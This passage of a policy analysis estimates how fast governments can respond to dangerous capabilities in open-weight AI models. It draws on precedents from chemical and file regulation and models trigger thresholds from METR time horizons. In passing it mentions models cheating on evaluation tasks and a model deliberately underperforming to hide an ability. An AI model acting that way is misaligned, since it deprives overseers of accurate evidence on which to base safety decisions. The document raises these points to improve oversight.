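The first open-weight model to match this capability, GLM-5.3, still needs expensive hardware. It has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, about a ninth as many as Kimi K3. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, its weights take up 160 gigabytes, which fits on a single server but is far too large for an ordinary graphics card.

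That barrier is also temporary. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the leading models within a year or less (from its list of research on *Open-weight models*). If this holds for cyber ability, someone will be able to run a model as capable as Mythos Preview on a home computer by about April 2027. Limits on commercial hosting would then not restrict it.

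## Late regulation of chemicals and of published files

Most of the delays measured so far come from a few months of 2026, but older cases give a longer record of how governments behave. Industrial chemicals stay in lungs, soil and air after governments ban them, and computer files keep circulating after officials order them taken down. The chemical cases are better documented, but the files are more like model weights because nobody can recall the copies.

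### Three chemicals

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) contains fourteen case studies of hazards. The agency asked experts on each hazard to identify when the early warnings came and describe how people used them. A second volume followed in 2013, and the two together cover all three chemicals in this table.

| Chemical | First credible warning | First binding action | Delay | What remained |
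|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos | 1898, from a British factory inspector (disputed) | 1931, British dust rules; ban in 1998–99 | 33 years, and about 100 to the ban | 250,000–400,000 further deaths expected in the EU |
| Leaded petrol | 1925 at the latest, from experts in the United States | 1970s, start of the phase-out | About 50 years | Lead in the environment |
| CFCs | 1974, from two chemists | 1978, US ban on use in aerosols; treaty in 1987 | 4 years, and 13 to the treaty | A damaged ozone layer until about 2066 over Antarctica |

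#### Asbestos

In 1898 Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, reported that asbestos dust was injuring workers. A medical inspector had looked at the dust under a microscope and seen sharp, glass-like particles. In 1906 a French inspector reported about 50 deaths among women in asbestos textile work. The same year, a London doctor told a British government inquiry about a patient who claimed to be the only survivor of ten people in his workroom, but nobody checked the claim. Officials looked into asbestos again in 1912 and 1917 and found too little evidence to go further, though by 1918 insurers in the United States and Canada were refusing to cover asbestos workers.

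The British government finally commissioned a health study in the late 1920s. A quarter of the 363 workers examined had asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs. Among those with at least 20 years' service, 66% had it. Dust controls followed in 1931.

Whether Britain took 33 years or about three to regulate asbestos depends on what counts as a warning. Bartrip (1998), in *Too little too late*, finds only isolated references to the danger before the late 1920s, with no compelling medical evidence and no sustained call for regulation. On this view, it is only in hindsight that those references look like proof that the government knew. Gee and Greenberg, in *Asbestos*, reply in effect that the evidence stayed weak because nobody carried out surveys of workers that were already possible. These points can both be true, in which case most of the delay before 1931 was evaluation latency, and officials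 acted within about a year of getting a proper study.

The rules they wrote had little effect. They covered only parts of the manufacturing process, although insulation workers and other users faced greater risks. The authorities brought just two prosecutions between 1931 and 1968. Meanwhile, scientists linked asbestos to worse diseases. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll reported that long-serving workers had ten times the normal risk of lung cancer. By 1964 most experts accepted that asbestos also causes mesothelioma, a cancer that usually kills within a year.

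Britain took another 34 years to ban asbestos. It was cheap, provided many jobs and prevented fires, and in 1967 *The Lancet* argued that it could save more lives than it endangered. Substitutes for most uses existed by the 1970s, but Gee and Greenberg report that industry cartels slowed their spread.

Mesothelioma appears on average about 40 years after a person first breathes asbestos dust. By the time workers fell ill, factories had usually reduced their dust levels, so a manufacturer could say that the deaths reflected old conditions and that the present ones were safe. Nobody could test this claim for another 20 to 40 years, a problem Gee and Greenberg call the "latency lacuna". An AI developer can similarly respond to a bad test result by pointing to the safeguards on its newest model, but evaluators with access to that model can check that claim in weeks.

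The Netherlands banned asbestos in 1993, and its government expected 52,600 victims between 1969 and 2030. By one estimate, a ban in 1965, just after experts had accepted the link with mesothelioma, would have spared about 34,000 of them. The other 18,600, more than a third, would have been victims anyway, presumably because they had already inhaled the dust or because asbestos was already in buildings around them.

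#### Leaded petrol

American companies began selling petrol with added lead in 1923. People had known since Roman times that lead affects the nervous system, and many experts warned of the likely harm at a one-day hearing in 1925, according to Needleman and Gee in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*. The following year, a committee set up by the US Surgeon General saw no good grounds for a ban and recommended further research. The United States had in effect adopted a monitor-then-act policy, but Congress never funded the recommended research, and for about four decades most of the research that was done came from the companies that made and sold the additive.

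Governments began to phase out leaded petrol in the 1970s. It was off the US market by 1986, according to *Ethyl lead gas history*, and the European phase-out under an international protocol ran from 1998 to 2005. Scientists had known all along that lead was poisonous, so most of the delay was decision latency.

Late action still did a great deal of good. *Lead in petrol* (1990), a review in a World Health Organization journal, reports that lead levels in Americans' blood fell from 1976 onwards, closely following the decline in leaded petrol. The ban could not help people already harmed by lead as children, but it protected children born afterwards.

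#### CFCs

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are gases that manufacturers used in spray cans, refrigerators and foams. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could drift into the stratosphere and destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet radiation. The United States banned them as aerosol propellants in 1978, and the European Community agreed to limit production voluntarily in 1979, according to a chronology from the University of Leicester. In 1987, 26 countries and the Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which restricted CFCs internationally. A 1990 revision set 2000 as the date for phasing them out.

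The response to CFCs was much faster than the response to asbestos or lead, partly because CFCs were easier to give up. Aerosols made up about 58% of CFC sales in 1976, and manufacturers could replace the CFCs in most of them with ordinary propellants. For refrigeration, companies already produced a related gas that does far less damage to ozone. In *The Precautionary Principle and the Environment*, Willi, Ravishankara and colleagues (2021) add that developing countries accounted for less than 5% of use, so an agreement among a limited number of governments could cover nearly all of it. The cost was so low that few consumers noticed the change.

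The other reason was visible damage. In May 1985 British scientists reported an unexpected hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and governments signed the treaty 28 months later. In the eleven years before that, a few countries restricted aerosols, but growth in other uses offset the reduction.

The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that full implementation of the treaty would avoid more than 280 million cases of skin cancer in the United States alone. But the treaty could not prevent the ozone hole. Willi and colleagues calculated what would have happened if the whole world had started replacing CFCs in 1975, using technology available then or soon afterwards. Ozone-destroying chlorine and bromine over the poles would have peaked about 30% lower, and the hole would have been smaller and closed about 25 years sooner. It would still have formed, because of gases that people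 had released before anyone knew of the danger.

Those gases leave the air very slowly. CFC-12, one of the two main types, has an average lifetime of 102 years, so about 60% of what people released in 1974 is still in the atmosphere. Old foams and refrigerators also keep leaking for decades. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* says ozone should return to 1980 levels by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. These dates come from a 2022 international assessment, and a new one is due in full at the end of 2026. This year's hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026) attributes its size to unusual weather and expects the recovery to continue.

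An exemption in the treaty may also slow the ozone layer's recovery. Negotiators exempted ozone-depleting substances that factories use up to make other chemicals, because they expected this use to decline and thought only about 0.5% of the material escaped. But the use grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024, and about 3.6% of the material now escapes, according to a study described in Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). At current rates, this could delay recovery outside the polar regions by six to eleven years. The exemption was reasonable given the forecast at the time, but it needed a review date. The exemption of open-weight models from the White House's review of new AI models raises the same concern.

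#### The EU's missed deadlines

Some of these delays date from a time of weaker laws and less science. Under the EU's modern chemicals law, the European Commission has three months to prepare a draft decision on a proposed restriction after scientific committees give their opinions on it.

*Four years later* (Tsakalogianni, 2026) reports that the Commission has systematically missed this deadline, with delays of 13 to 47 months. In April 2022 the Commission published a list of 22 especially hazardous chemicals and groups of chemicals to restrict first. Progress on 14 of them has effectively stopped. Delays for six groups total 167 months, or about 28 each, and campaigners link them to an estimated 98,000 tonnes of pollution. Tsakalogianni works with the European Environmental Bureau, which campaigns for stricter rules, and the tonnage depends on its assumptions. But the European Ombudsman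 also found that the pattern of delay amounted to maladministration.

Here the experts have finished their assessment and the Commission has the power to act, so almost all of the delay is decision latency. A legal deadline has not shortened it much. When the Commission misses the deadline, the chemical stays on sale, and people who want that outcome have an incentive to keep raising objections.

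### Three published files

Published files are harder to control than chemicals, because anyone can copy a file, while making chemicals requires factories that inspectors can visit. Governments learned this well before anyone published a powerful AI model.

#### PGP

In June 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting messages. It gave ordinary people encryption that, as far as anyone knew, governments could not break. US export law treated strong encryption as a munition, but friends of Zimmermann put the program on public networks in the United States, and copies soon appeared abroad.

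In January 1991 a bill in the US Senate urged makers of communications equipment to ensure that the government could read messages when the law allowed it. Zimmermann published PGP sooner because he feared that the bill would pass. A government that debates restrictions for months before it can impose a hold may similarly encourage a developer to publish model weights early.

Federal investigators opened a criminal case against Zimmermann in 1993 and closed it without charges in January 1996. By then MIT Press had published PGP's code as a book, which people could lawfully export, scan and turn back into software. The government relaxed most of its export controls on encryption in 2000. It never removed PGP from circulation, and nobody knows how many copies existed.

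#### The Liberator pistol

In early May 2013, Defense Distributed, a group in Texas led by Cody Wilson, published files for 3D-printing a plastic pistol called the Liberator. Wilson had announced the project in 2012, and Congressman Steve Israel had called for a ban on printed guns that December.

*Forbes* reported that people downloaded the files more than 100,000 times in two days. Within about three days of publication, the State Department ordered Defense Distributed to take them down while it considered whether publishing them broke export law. The group complied, but file-sharing sites already had copies.

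Few government orders come faster than that. If the downloads were spread evenly, there were about 2,000 an hour. At that rate, even an order issued at the moment of publication and carried out as quickly as Anthropic's shutdown of Fable 5 would have taken effect after nearly 10,000 downloads. Officials had nine months' notice of the project and could have used that time to seek a court order or a clearer law. The lawsuits over whether the group could republish the files went on for years, while anyone could still find them elsewhere.

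The Liberator was a crude single-shot gun, and it did not cause the wave of untraceable shootings that some people predicted. But other designers kept working, and in 2020 an anonymous group published plans for the FGC-9, a semi-automatic gun that people can make without regulated gun parts. Fighters in Myanmar's civil war have since used it. Even an accurate assessment of the Liberator in 2013 would have been a poor guide to later designs, just as the early tests of GLM-5.2 were a poor guide to GLM-5.3.

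#### Stable Diffusion

Stable Diffusion is a model that makes pictures from written descriptions. The London company Stability AI released the model's weights to the public on 22 August 2022. The model ran on a good home computer, and users could switch off its filter against sexual images with a small change to the code.

The risk was already apparent. OpenAI had kept its image generator, DALL-E 2, on its servers and removed explicit pictures from the training data. In September 2022, about a month after Stable Diffusion's release, US Congresswoman Anna Eshoo wrote to White House officials about the violent and pornographic images people were making with it. She asked them to address such releases, including through export controls, but they issued no order against the model.

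In October 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes images of child sexual abuse, reported that users of one dark web forum had posted 20,254 AI-generated images in a month. Its analysts examined about 11,000 of them and judged nearly 3,000 to be criminal under British law. The charity found that offenders favoured open models, which they could run privately and train further on pictures of real victims. That December, researchers at Stanford University identified more than 1,000 verified abuse images in a public dataset used to train Stable Diffusion.

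In November 2022, Stability AI tried to correct the problem by removing explicit images from the training data for version 2. Many users disliked the results and stayed with version 1.5. In August 2024, Runway, which had published version 1.5, took it down from Hugging Face, but other users put copies back there. Version 1.5 had been among the most popular image models on the site for almost two years, and nobody has a reliable count of the copies.

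In February 2025 the British government introduced a bill to make it a crime to possess, create or distribute AI tools designed to produce child abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. The government described Britain as the first country to do this. Even if Parliament had passed the bill that day, the law would have come 30 months after Stable Diffusion's release and 16 months after the charity's report. The images were already illegal. The new offence covers models adapted to make them, but not Stable Diffusion itself, which has many lawful users. The law can therefore deter and punish offenders, but the original weights remain as available as before.

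| File | Warning | Publication | First official action | Copies by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGP | January 1991 | June 1991 | Criminal investigation in 1993; no charges | Unknown |
| Liberator | December 2012 at the latest | May 2013 | Takedown order within about 3 days | More than 100,000 downloads |
| Stable Diffusion | 2022, before and just after release | August 2022 | None against the model; British bill on abuse tools in February 2025 | Unknown |

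Governments had some warning before each publication but did not use it to prevent any of the releases. Only the State Department ordered anyone to take a file down, and it did so under an existing export law.

### False alarms and selection

A list of late regulations is bound to make delay look dangerous. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) acknowledges that most of its cases are "false negatives", real hazards against which nobody took preventive action. Such a collection cannot show how often waiting ends badly. Asking experts to find the earliest warning of a hazard that later proved real also makes the delays look longer. Bartrip makes essentially this complaint about asbestos.

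The agency tried to fill the gap. While preparing the first volume, it invited industry representatives to submit examples of unnecessary precaution, but received none it considered suitable. In the second, it published a study of alleged false alarms, Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, which builds on a 2007 article in *Risk Analysis*.

Hansen and Tickner searched books, articles and websites, interviewed experts, and found 88 cases that somebody had described as over-regulation. They accepted a case as a regulatory false alarm only if a government had actually imposed a measure and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" that the suspected risk did not exist. On the scale they used, high confidence begins at 67%. Four cases passed:

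- the US response to swine flu in 1976
- restrictions on the sweetener saccharin
- restrictions on food irradiation
- measures against southern corn leaf blight, a plant disease.

Hansen and Tickner concluded that the risk was real in about a third of the 88 cases and thought the evidence was still unsettled in another third. Most of the others involved alarms that led to no regulation, or rules that reduced one risk while increasing another. Hansen and Tickner concluded that false alarms are rare compared with missed hazards and that fear of false alarms should not prevent justified precautions.

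The figure of 4 in 88 depends heavily on how unsettled cases are counted. Among the cases with a clear answer, about 29 were real risks and 4 were false alarms, so about 12% were false. If every unsettled case turned out to be harmless, the share of false alarms would be just over half. One unsettled case was the fear that mobile phones cause brain cancer, and in 2024 a large review commissioned by the World Health Organization found no such link. Evidence of safety is also harder to get once a government has banned something, because few people then use it.

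Hansen and Tickner tested only part of the complaint against precaution. Critics also object to excessive rules against small but real dangers. Two of the books in the study, for example, argued that acid rain posed little threat to American forests. Hansen and Tickner classified it as a real risk because it had damaged some sensitive forests, especially high-altitude spruce and fir. The damage shows that the danger existed, but not that the rules were worth their cost. A collection of disputed cases also cannot show what share of all regulations is mistaken. The Cambridge Network, commenting on the agency's second volume, summarises the critics' view that the precautionary principle is a blunt instrument that can kill new technologies.

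The study shows that precaution can itself cause irreversible harm. The campaign against swine flu caused some deaths and diverted resources from other health risks. In the other three cases, most of the harm was economic.

#### Public encryption

The encryption program PGP spread until it could not be recalled, but most of the harm that officials feared did not follow. During the 1990s the FBI warned that strong encryption would prevent it from investigating terrorists and drug traffickers. US courts began collecting data on encrypted wiretaps about a decade after PGP's release. Until 2012, when they recorded four, they had recorded no cases in which encryption kept investigators from reading the messages.

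These figures leave out wiretaps that investigators never requested because they expected encryption to defeat them. The conflict returned in the 2010s, when phones and messaging services began to encrypt data automatically. Police say this protects serious criminals, including people who share images of child abuse. But the same encryption protects payments, medical records and private conversations for billions of people. A successful ban in 1991 would probably have been a serious mistake that was hard to discover, because officials could have taken the absence of harm as proof that the ban was working.

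PGP is a weaker precedent for AI models that can attack computers. Encryption mainly protects the person who uses it, and its danger lay in making criminals harder to catch. A model that writes working attacks gives a criminal a new ability to do damage. PGP supports the more limited conclusion that a file's escape from control is not in itself evidence of serious harm.

### What carries over to AI

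Speed is the greatest difference between the chemicals and AI. Producers took decades to build the asbestos and CFC industries, so even a slow government had time to prevent much of the eventual harm. An open-weight model equal to Mythos Preview at writing attacks appeared 4.7 months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The US ban on CFC aerosols, the fastest binding action in the chemical cases, took about ten times as long. Even if the European Commission met its three-month deadline, that step alone would take nearly two-thirds of the 4.7 months.

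Evidence about a model's ability to attack software arrives much faster than evidence that a dust causes cancer, so evaluation latency is probably shorter for cyberattacks than it was in the chemical cases. Those cases may be a better guide to harms that emerge slowly as people use AI.

Decision latency was shortest where officials already had a law to use, as with Fable 5. The State Department acted against the Liberator within about three days. The Montreal Protocol, a new agreement between governments, came 13 years after the first warning.

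Late action also achieves less against a file than against a chemical. The damage from CFCs grew with the amount released, so every year of reduced production helped, but stopping a developer's next release does nothing about copies of the last one. Files also don't break down over time as CFCs do. Old models lose users as better ones appear, but Stable Diffusion 1.5 remained popular for two years even though its developers offered newer versions.

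A chemical also stays the same after its release. Asbestos fibres were as dangerous in 1898 as in 1998, although people knew more about them by the later date. Files can become more dangerous when other people improve them, as happened with the printed guns and the adapted versions of Stable Diffusion.

The CFC case is the most encouraging precedent because few governments needed to agree and good substitutes were ready. Similarly, the most capable open-weight models come from a small number of companies, mostly in China and the United States, and a hosted model is a reasonable substitute for published weights for many ordinary customers. But hosted models don't suit people who need to keep data on their own machines or want independence from a foreign supplier. The Chinese and US governments also compete over AI in a way that the countries behind the Montreal Protocol did not compete over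 aerosol sprays.

The ozone treaty also benefited from a visible disaster that came early. When scientists reported the ozone hole in 1985, governments could still prevent most of the potential damage by cutting production of ozone-depleting chemicals. The first visible disaster from an open-weight model, however, would come after the weights had spread.

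## How much warning the policy needs

The cases so far allow a rough estimate of how early an alarm has to sound. The ranges and probabilities below are our own, and combine durations from those cases with current measurements of how fast AI is improving. Most of the cases date from 2026 and concern cyberattacks.

### Three response times

A government that learns of a dangerous capability can issue an order under its existing powers, negotiate a voluntary regime with developers, or pass a new law.

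| | Order against a hosted model | Voluntary regime | New law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | 7–48 days | 7–48 days | 7–48 days |
| Decision | 3–14 days | 120–135 days | 22–63 months, including the wait until it applies |
| Effect | 5 hours to 15 days | 0–59 days | Included above |
| Response time | 10–77 days | 127–242 days (4–8 months) | 22–65 months |

Seven days is about the minimum for a careful evaluation. METR's standard evaluation needs at least one to two weeks, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The thousand or so test runs could in theory finish in a day, but staff must first learn how the model behaves and choose tools for it. Afterwards they restart broken runs and check whether the model cheated. The 48 days are the sum of the 22 days CAISI spent assessing GLM-5.2 and the 26 days OpenAI needed to settle what its tests of Astra meant.

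The fast estimate for the order is based on Fable 5, which the Commerce Department restricted three days after its public release and Anthropic shut down within five hours. The slow estimate allows two weeks for a contested decision, which is a guess, plus the 15 days' notice that OpenAI gave users of GPT-4o.

The White House took about 120 days after the Mythos Preview announcement to finish its voluntary review framework. It took 135 days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in to add dates to its accord with developers, and the latest of those dates falls 59 days after that.

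The fastest law in the table is New York's RAISE Act, at about 22 months, but it gives nobody the power to stop a release. The EU's AI Act does provide that power, and it took 63 months to become enforceable. A law that could prevent publication of a model's weights may therefore take closer to 63 months than 22.

None of these ranges covers biological weapons. Anthropic spent more than nine months on that question without reaching a clear answer. If an evaluation took that long, the ten-day order would take most of a year.

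### Which responses arrive in time

Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for 14 days after announcing the model. OpenAI released Astra 28 days after first concluding that it might be critically dangerous. The diffusion lag for cyber ability is roughly four to seven months. The table gives the chance that each response takes effect within each of these periods, assuming that every duration within its range is equally likely and that outside evaluators start work on the first day.

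| Response | 14 days (GLM-5.3) | 28 days (Astra) | 4–7 months (diffusion lag) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order under existing powers | 6% | 27% | 100% |
| Voluntary regime | 0% | 0% | 35% |
| New law | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Only an order has any chance of stopping a release that is weeks away, and even an order usually arrives too late. The developer would have to hold the release for 77 days to cover the whole range.

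An order to one company does not stop its rivals, so the 100% is less impressive than it looks. Suppose Anthropic had opened Mythos Preview to the public in April and the government had ordered it shut. The order would have taken effect 66 to 133 days before GLM-5.3 gave everyone a similar ability to write attacks. That time is valuable to people repairing software, but the order could not have extended it.

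A voluntary regime negotiated from scratch is in place before the diffusion lag ends about a third of the time. Once it exists, officials can use it for the next model without negotiating again, so this low success rate applies mainly to the first capability that surprises them. Even the fastest law arrives 15 months after the longest estimated lag has ended.

### Turning time into a safety margin

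A government that cannot respond faster can start earlier, by acting when a model reaches some fraction of the dangerous level. If ability doubles every d months and the response takes L months, then ability grows during the response by a factor of

2^(L/d).

The trigger has to be below the dangerous level by the factor that the measured quantity grows during the response. If that quantity doubles every four months, a six-month response allows one and a half doublings, so the trigger should be at about 1/2.8 of the dangerous level. A two-year response allows six doublings, which puts the trigger at 1/64 of the dangerous level.

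The best-known doubling times come from METR, which measures a model's time horizon. This is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. METR (2026) re-estimated the trend in January with 228 tasks, most of them in software.

| Source | Models | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Since 2019 | 196 days (6.5 months) |
| METR | Since 2023 | 131 days (4.3 months) |
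| METR | Since 2024 | 89 days (2.9 months) |
| UK AISI, cyber tasks | Early 2023 to mid-2025 | About 8 months at most |

A doubling time of four months is close to METR's estimate for models since 2023, which has a margin of error from 107 to 161 days. The estimate also depends on the choice of tasks. METR had put it at 165 days using an earlier set of 170 tasks.

Progress may since have sped up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on the company's internal data. It found that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast over the past year as over the year before, probably in large part because AI was doing more of the research, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI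 that builds better AI), puts the speedup at roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders cannot properly check the finding because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The finding also concerns a general index of ability, not time horizons. If time horizons sped up equally, their doubling time would now be two months instead of four.

| Response time | Doubling every 8 months | Every 4 months | Every 3 months | Every 2 months |
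|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 months (a slow order) | 1/1.2 | 1/1.5 | 1/1.8 | 1/2.4 |
| 6 months (a voluntary regime) | 1/1.7 | 1/2.8 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| 24 months (a fast law) | 1/8 | 1/64 | 1/256 | 1/4,096 |

The growth rate makes little difference if the response is an order, but it determines whether early triggers are practical if the response is a law. With fast growth, the trigger for a law would have to fire when an ability is at 1/4,096 of its dangerous level, which nobody could recognise.

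The formula also assumes a constant doubling time. If AI keeps speeding up its own development, each doubling will take less time than the last. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Growth is then 2.9-fold instead of 2.8-fold over six months, but about 415-fold instead of 64-fold over two years.

Waiting for the next scheduled test also adds to the response time. If ability doubles every four months, it grows eightfold between annual tests and 1.7-fold between quarterly ones. The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) warns that annual assessments will be too slow if AI transforms the economy and security in the late 2020s. It recommends tracking several indicators continuously and agreeing in advance on concrete triggers, such as AI completing software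 projects that take several weeks.

### What the ratio can mean

Ratios are meaningful for time horizons, because a four-hour task is twice as long as a two-hour one, but not for most test scores. For example, GPT-5.5 scores 158 on Epoch AI's general index, and 1/2.8 of that is 56. The original GPT-4 scored 126 in 2023, so a trigger at 56 would have gone off before anyone used the index to look for danger.

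Biology lacks a natural scale too. UK AISI found that people without scientific training who used leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. This shows that the models help, but nobody can say what result would correspond to 1/64 of the help needed to build a weapon.

Time horizons, too, are an uneven measure of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and found that those that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A model's time horizon can therefore rise from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A trigger set in the range of minutes thus gives less warning than the formula suggests.

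Measurement is also poor near the top of the scale. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper end is more than twelve times the lower, so the uncertainty is far larger than a safety margin of 2.8. In May, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The trigger that Sarma and colleagues suggest, software projects of several weeks, would be at least five times that limit. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), still describes the relevant abilities as getting harder to measure. Early triggers are easier to measure, because evaluators have many more short tasks than long ones.

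The human task times behind the scale are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that treating these times differently changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but that a systematic error in them could shift the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At a four-month doubling time, a factor of 2.3 equals nearly five months of growth, which is most of a six-month margin. A cautious regulator would multiply it by the factor of 2.8 for six months of growth and put the six-month trigger at 1/6.5.

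A deeper objection is that benchmark tasks are tidier than real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared projections of METR's time horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google staff use AI in their work. At 80% reliability, the projected horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. OpenAI's figure was also growing much more slowly than the projections. A factor of 33 is about 20 months of growth at a four-month doubling time, so a regulator who relied on the benchmarks could act well over a year too early.

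This objection applies to some dangers more than others. Writing a working attack on a browser is much like a benchmark task, because a computer can check at once whether the attack worked, and the AI can try again if it failed. Running a secret weapons programme is more like ordinary office work, with vague goals, missing information and other people to persuade. Benchmark scores therefore probably give a fair picture of how well an AI could write such an attack, but greatly overstate how well it could run such a programme.

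### Testing the triggers on Mythos Preview

Mythos Preview provides a rough check of the formula. In April 2026 it became the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a simulated attack built by the UK institute that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Suppose a regulator had treated 20 hours as the dangerous level and had watched METR's time horizons. The results are only indicative because this mixes two scales, with METR's tasks being mostly software work and the attack being a single test.

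| Trigger | Time horizon | Earliest model past it in METR's figures | Warning before Mythos Preview | Models of 2025 past it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2.8 | 7.1 hours | Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 2 months | 0 of 10 |
| 1/6.5 | 3.1 hours | GPT-5, August 2025 | 8 months | 2 of 10 |
| 1/64 | 19 minutes | o1, December 2024, or an earlier model | At least 16 months | 10 of 10 |

The six-month trigger would have given two months' warning because ability did not grow steadily. Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours in November 2025. Opus 4.6 more than doubled that two and a half months later, and Mythos Preview followed two months after that. In January, Cotra forecast a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, but seven weeks later judged this much too low.

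Single skills can grow faster still. The number of attack tasks that Z.ai's models solved on ExploitGym rose from 29 to 105 in the 59 days between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. That amounts to doubling about every 32 days, and at that rate even a ten-week order would need a trigger at roughly 1/5.

The more cautious trigger, at 1/6.5, looks good in the table only because METR later raised its estimate of GPT-5's time horizon. The first estimate was 138 minutes, below the trigger, and the revised one, from January 2026, was 214 minutes. A regulator using the figures available at the time would have waited until Opus 4.5 in November, about four and a half months before Mythos Preview. METR published the Opus 4.5 result 25 days after the model's release, which would have cut the warning to about three and a half months.

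The last column shows the downside of early triggers. The ten models are those from 2025 in METR's January figures, and none of them completed the simulated attack. A trigger at 19 minutes would have gone off for all ten. It would have been right to start drafting a law in response, though probably late for a two-year process. But blocking the releases would have been a mistake in all ten cases, and the public would have lost more than a year of useful products.

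Setting the trigger earlier also magnifies the effect of mistakes about the growth rate. A trigger at 1/64 gives just enough warning if ability doubles every four months and the response takes two years. If ability instead doubles every eight months, the alarm comes four years before the danger, and two years of restrictions achieve nothing. If it doubles every two months, the alarm comes only one year before, and the law is a year late. With a trigger at 1/2.8, the same errors make the law six months early or three months late.

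### The chance of missing the sign

So far the calculation has assumed that somebody notices the sign. Evaluators may not test for the ability, may fail to draw it out of the model, or may be testing a model that deliberately does badly. The chance that the policy works is the chance of detection in time multiplied by the chance that the response then fits into the time left. If evaluators detect 70% of dangerous capabilities in time, and half of the responses then take effect before the irreversible step, the policy works in

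0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35,

or 35% of cases.

Replacing the 50% with the chances calculated earlier gives a combined estimate for each response. An order under existing powers would work 4% of the time against a release 14 days away, 19% against one 28 days away, and 70% against the diffusion lag. A voluntary regime would work against the diffusion lag 25% of the time, and a new law would never work against it.

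Nobody has measured the 70%. In the cyber cases of 2026, evaluators missed little that later proved important, but they were often surprised. *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (Geo News, 2026) reports that UK AISI admitted the speed of progress had caught it off guard when OpenAI's models broke into the institute's hardest simulated network. An institute that underestimates the next model may not have a hard enough test ready for it.

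When the two chances differ, improving the lower one helps more than improving the higher one by the same amount. With a 70% chance of detection and a 50% chance that the response fits, the policy succeeds 35% of the time. Raising detection to 90% increases that to 45%, while raising the chance that the response fits to 70% increases it to 49%. Perfect detection alone would increase it only to 50%.

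A policy against irreversible steps also has to work every time. If three separate dangerous capabilities arrive and the policy has a 35% chance of stopping each one, it has only a 4% chance of stopping all three. If detection and response each worked 90% of the time, that chance would be 53%.

### Which assumption matters most

An order against a release that is 28 days away has a 19% chance of working. The next table starts from this case and changes one assumption at a time.

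| Assumption (starting value) | Worse | Chance of success | Better | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time the developer leaves (28 days) | 14 days | 4% | 60 days | 52% |
| Longest evaluation (48 days) | 9 months | 4% | 7 days | 48% |
| Longest decision (14 days) | 45 days | 13% | 3 days | 23% |
| Longest time to take effect (15 days) | 30 days | 15% | 5 hours | 24% |
| Chance of detection (70%) | 50% | 13% | 90% | 24% |

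The time the developer leaves before release matters most, followed closely by how long the evaluation takes. This ranking depends partly on how far each assumption varies, but the ranges reflect real differences. Developers have published weights with no hold, and Anthropic's biological evaluation lasted nine months. Having officials decide in three days instead of two weeks helps much less, because the evaluators have usually used up the time by then.

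If the developer gives officials its own test results on the first day, and officials trust those results, the response no longer includes time for evaluation. The order then takes 3 to 29 days, and its chance of stopping a release 28 days away rises from 19% to 67%. Once the developer waits longer than the slowest response takes, the chance stays at 70% however long the wait, and only better detection can raise it.

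None of the changes in this table gives enough warning to pass a new law. Legislators have to start before the capability exists, so the growth rate is the most important assumption. A law that takes two years has to be triggered at 1/8 of the dangerous level if the capability doubles every eight months, and at 1/4,096 if it doubles every two months.

### Where the estimate is weakest

The estimate rests on very few cases. The fast end of the order's range comes from a single order to a company that chose to comply. The range for voluntary regimes comes from two negotiations under the same US administration. Both ranges may overstate the next delay, because officials learn. CAISI, for example, was 11 days quicker with GLM-5.3 than with GLM-5.2. The ranges may also understate it, because a company that expects an order has reason to prepare a lawsuit, or to release sooner as Phil Zimmermann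 did with PGP.

The durations also depend on one another. Strong evidence shortens the evaluation, persuades officials quickly and makes a court less likely to intervene, while unclear evidence has the opposite effects. The calculation therefore probably understates how often responses are very fast or very slow.

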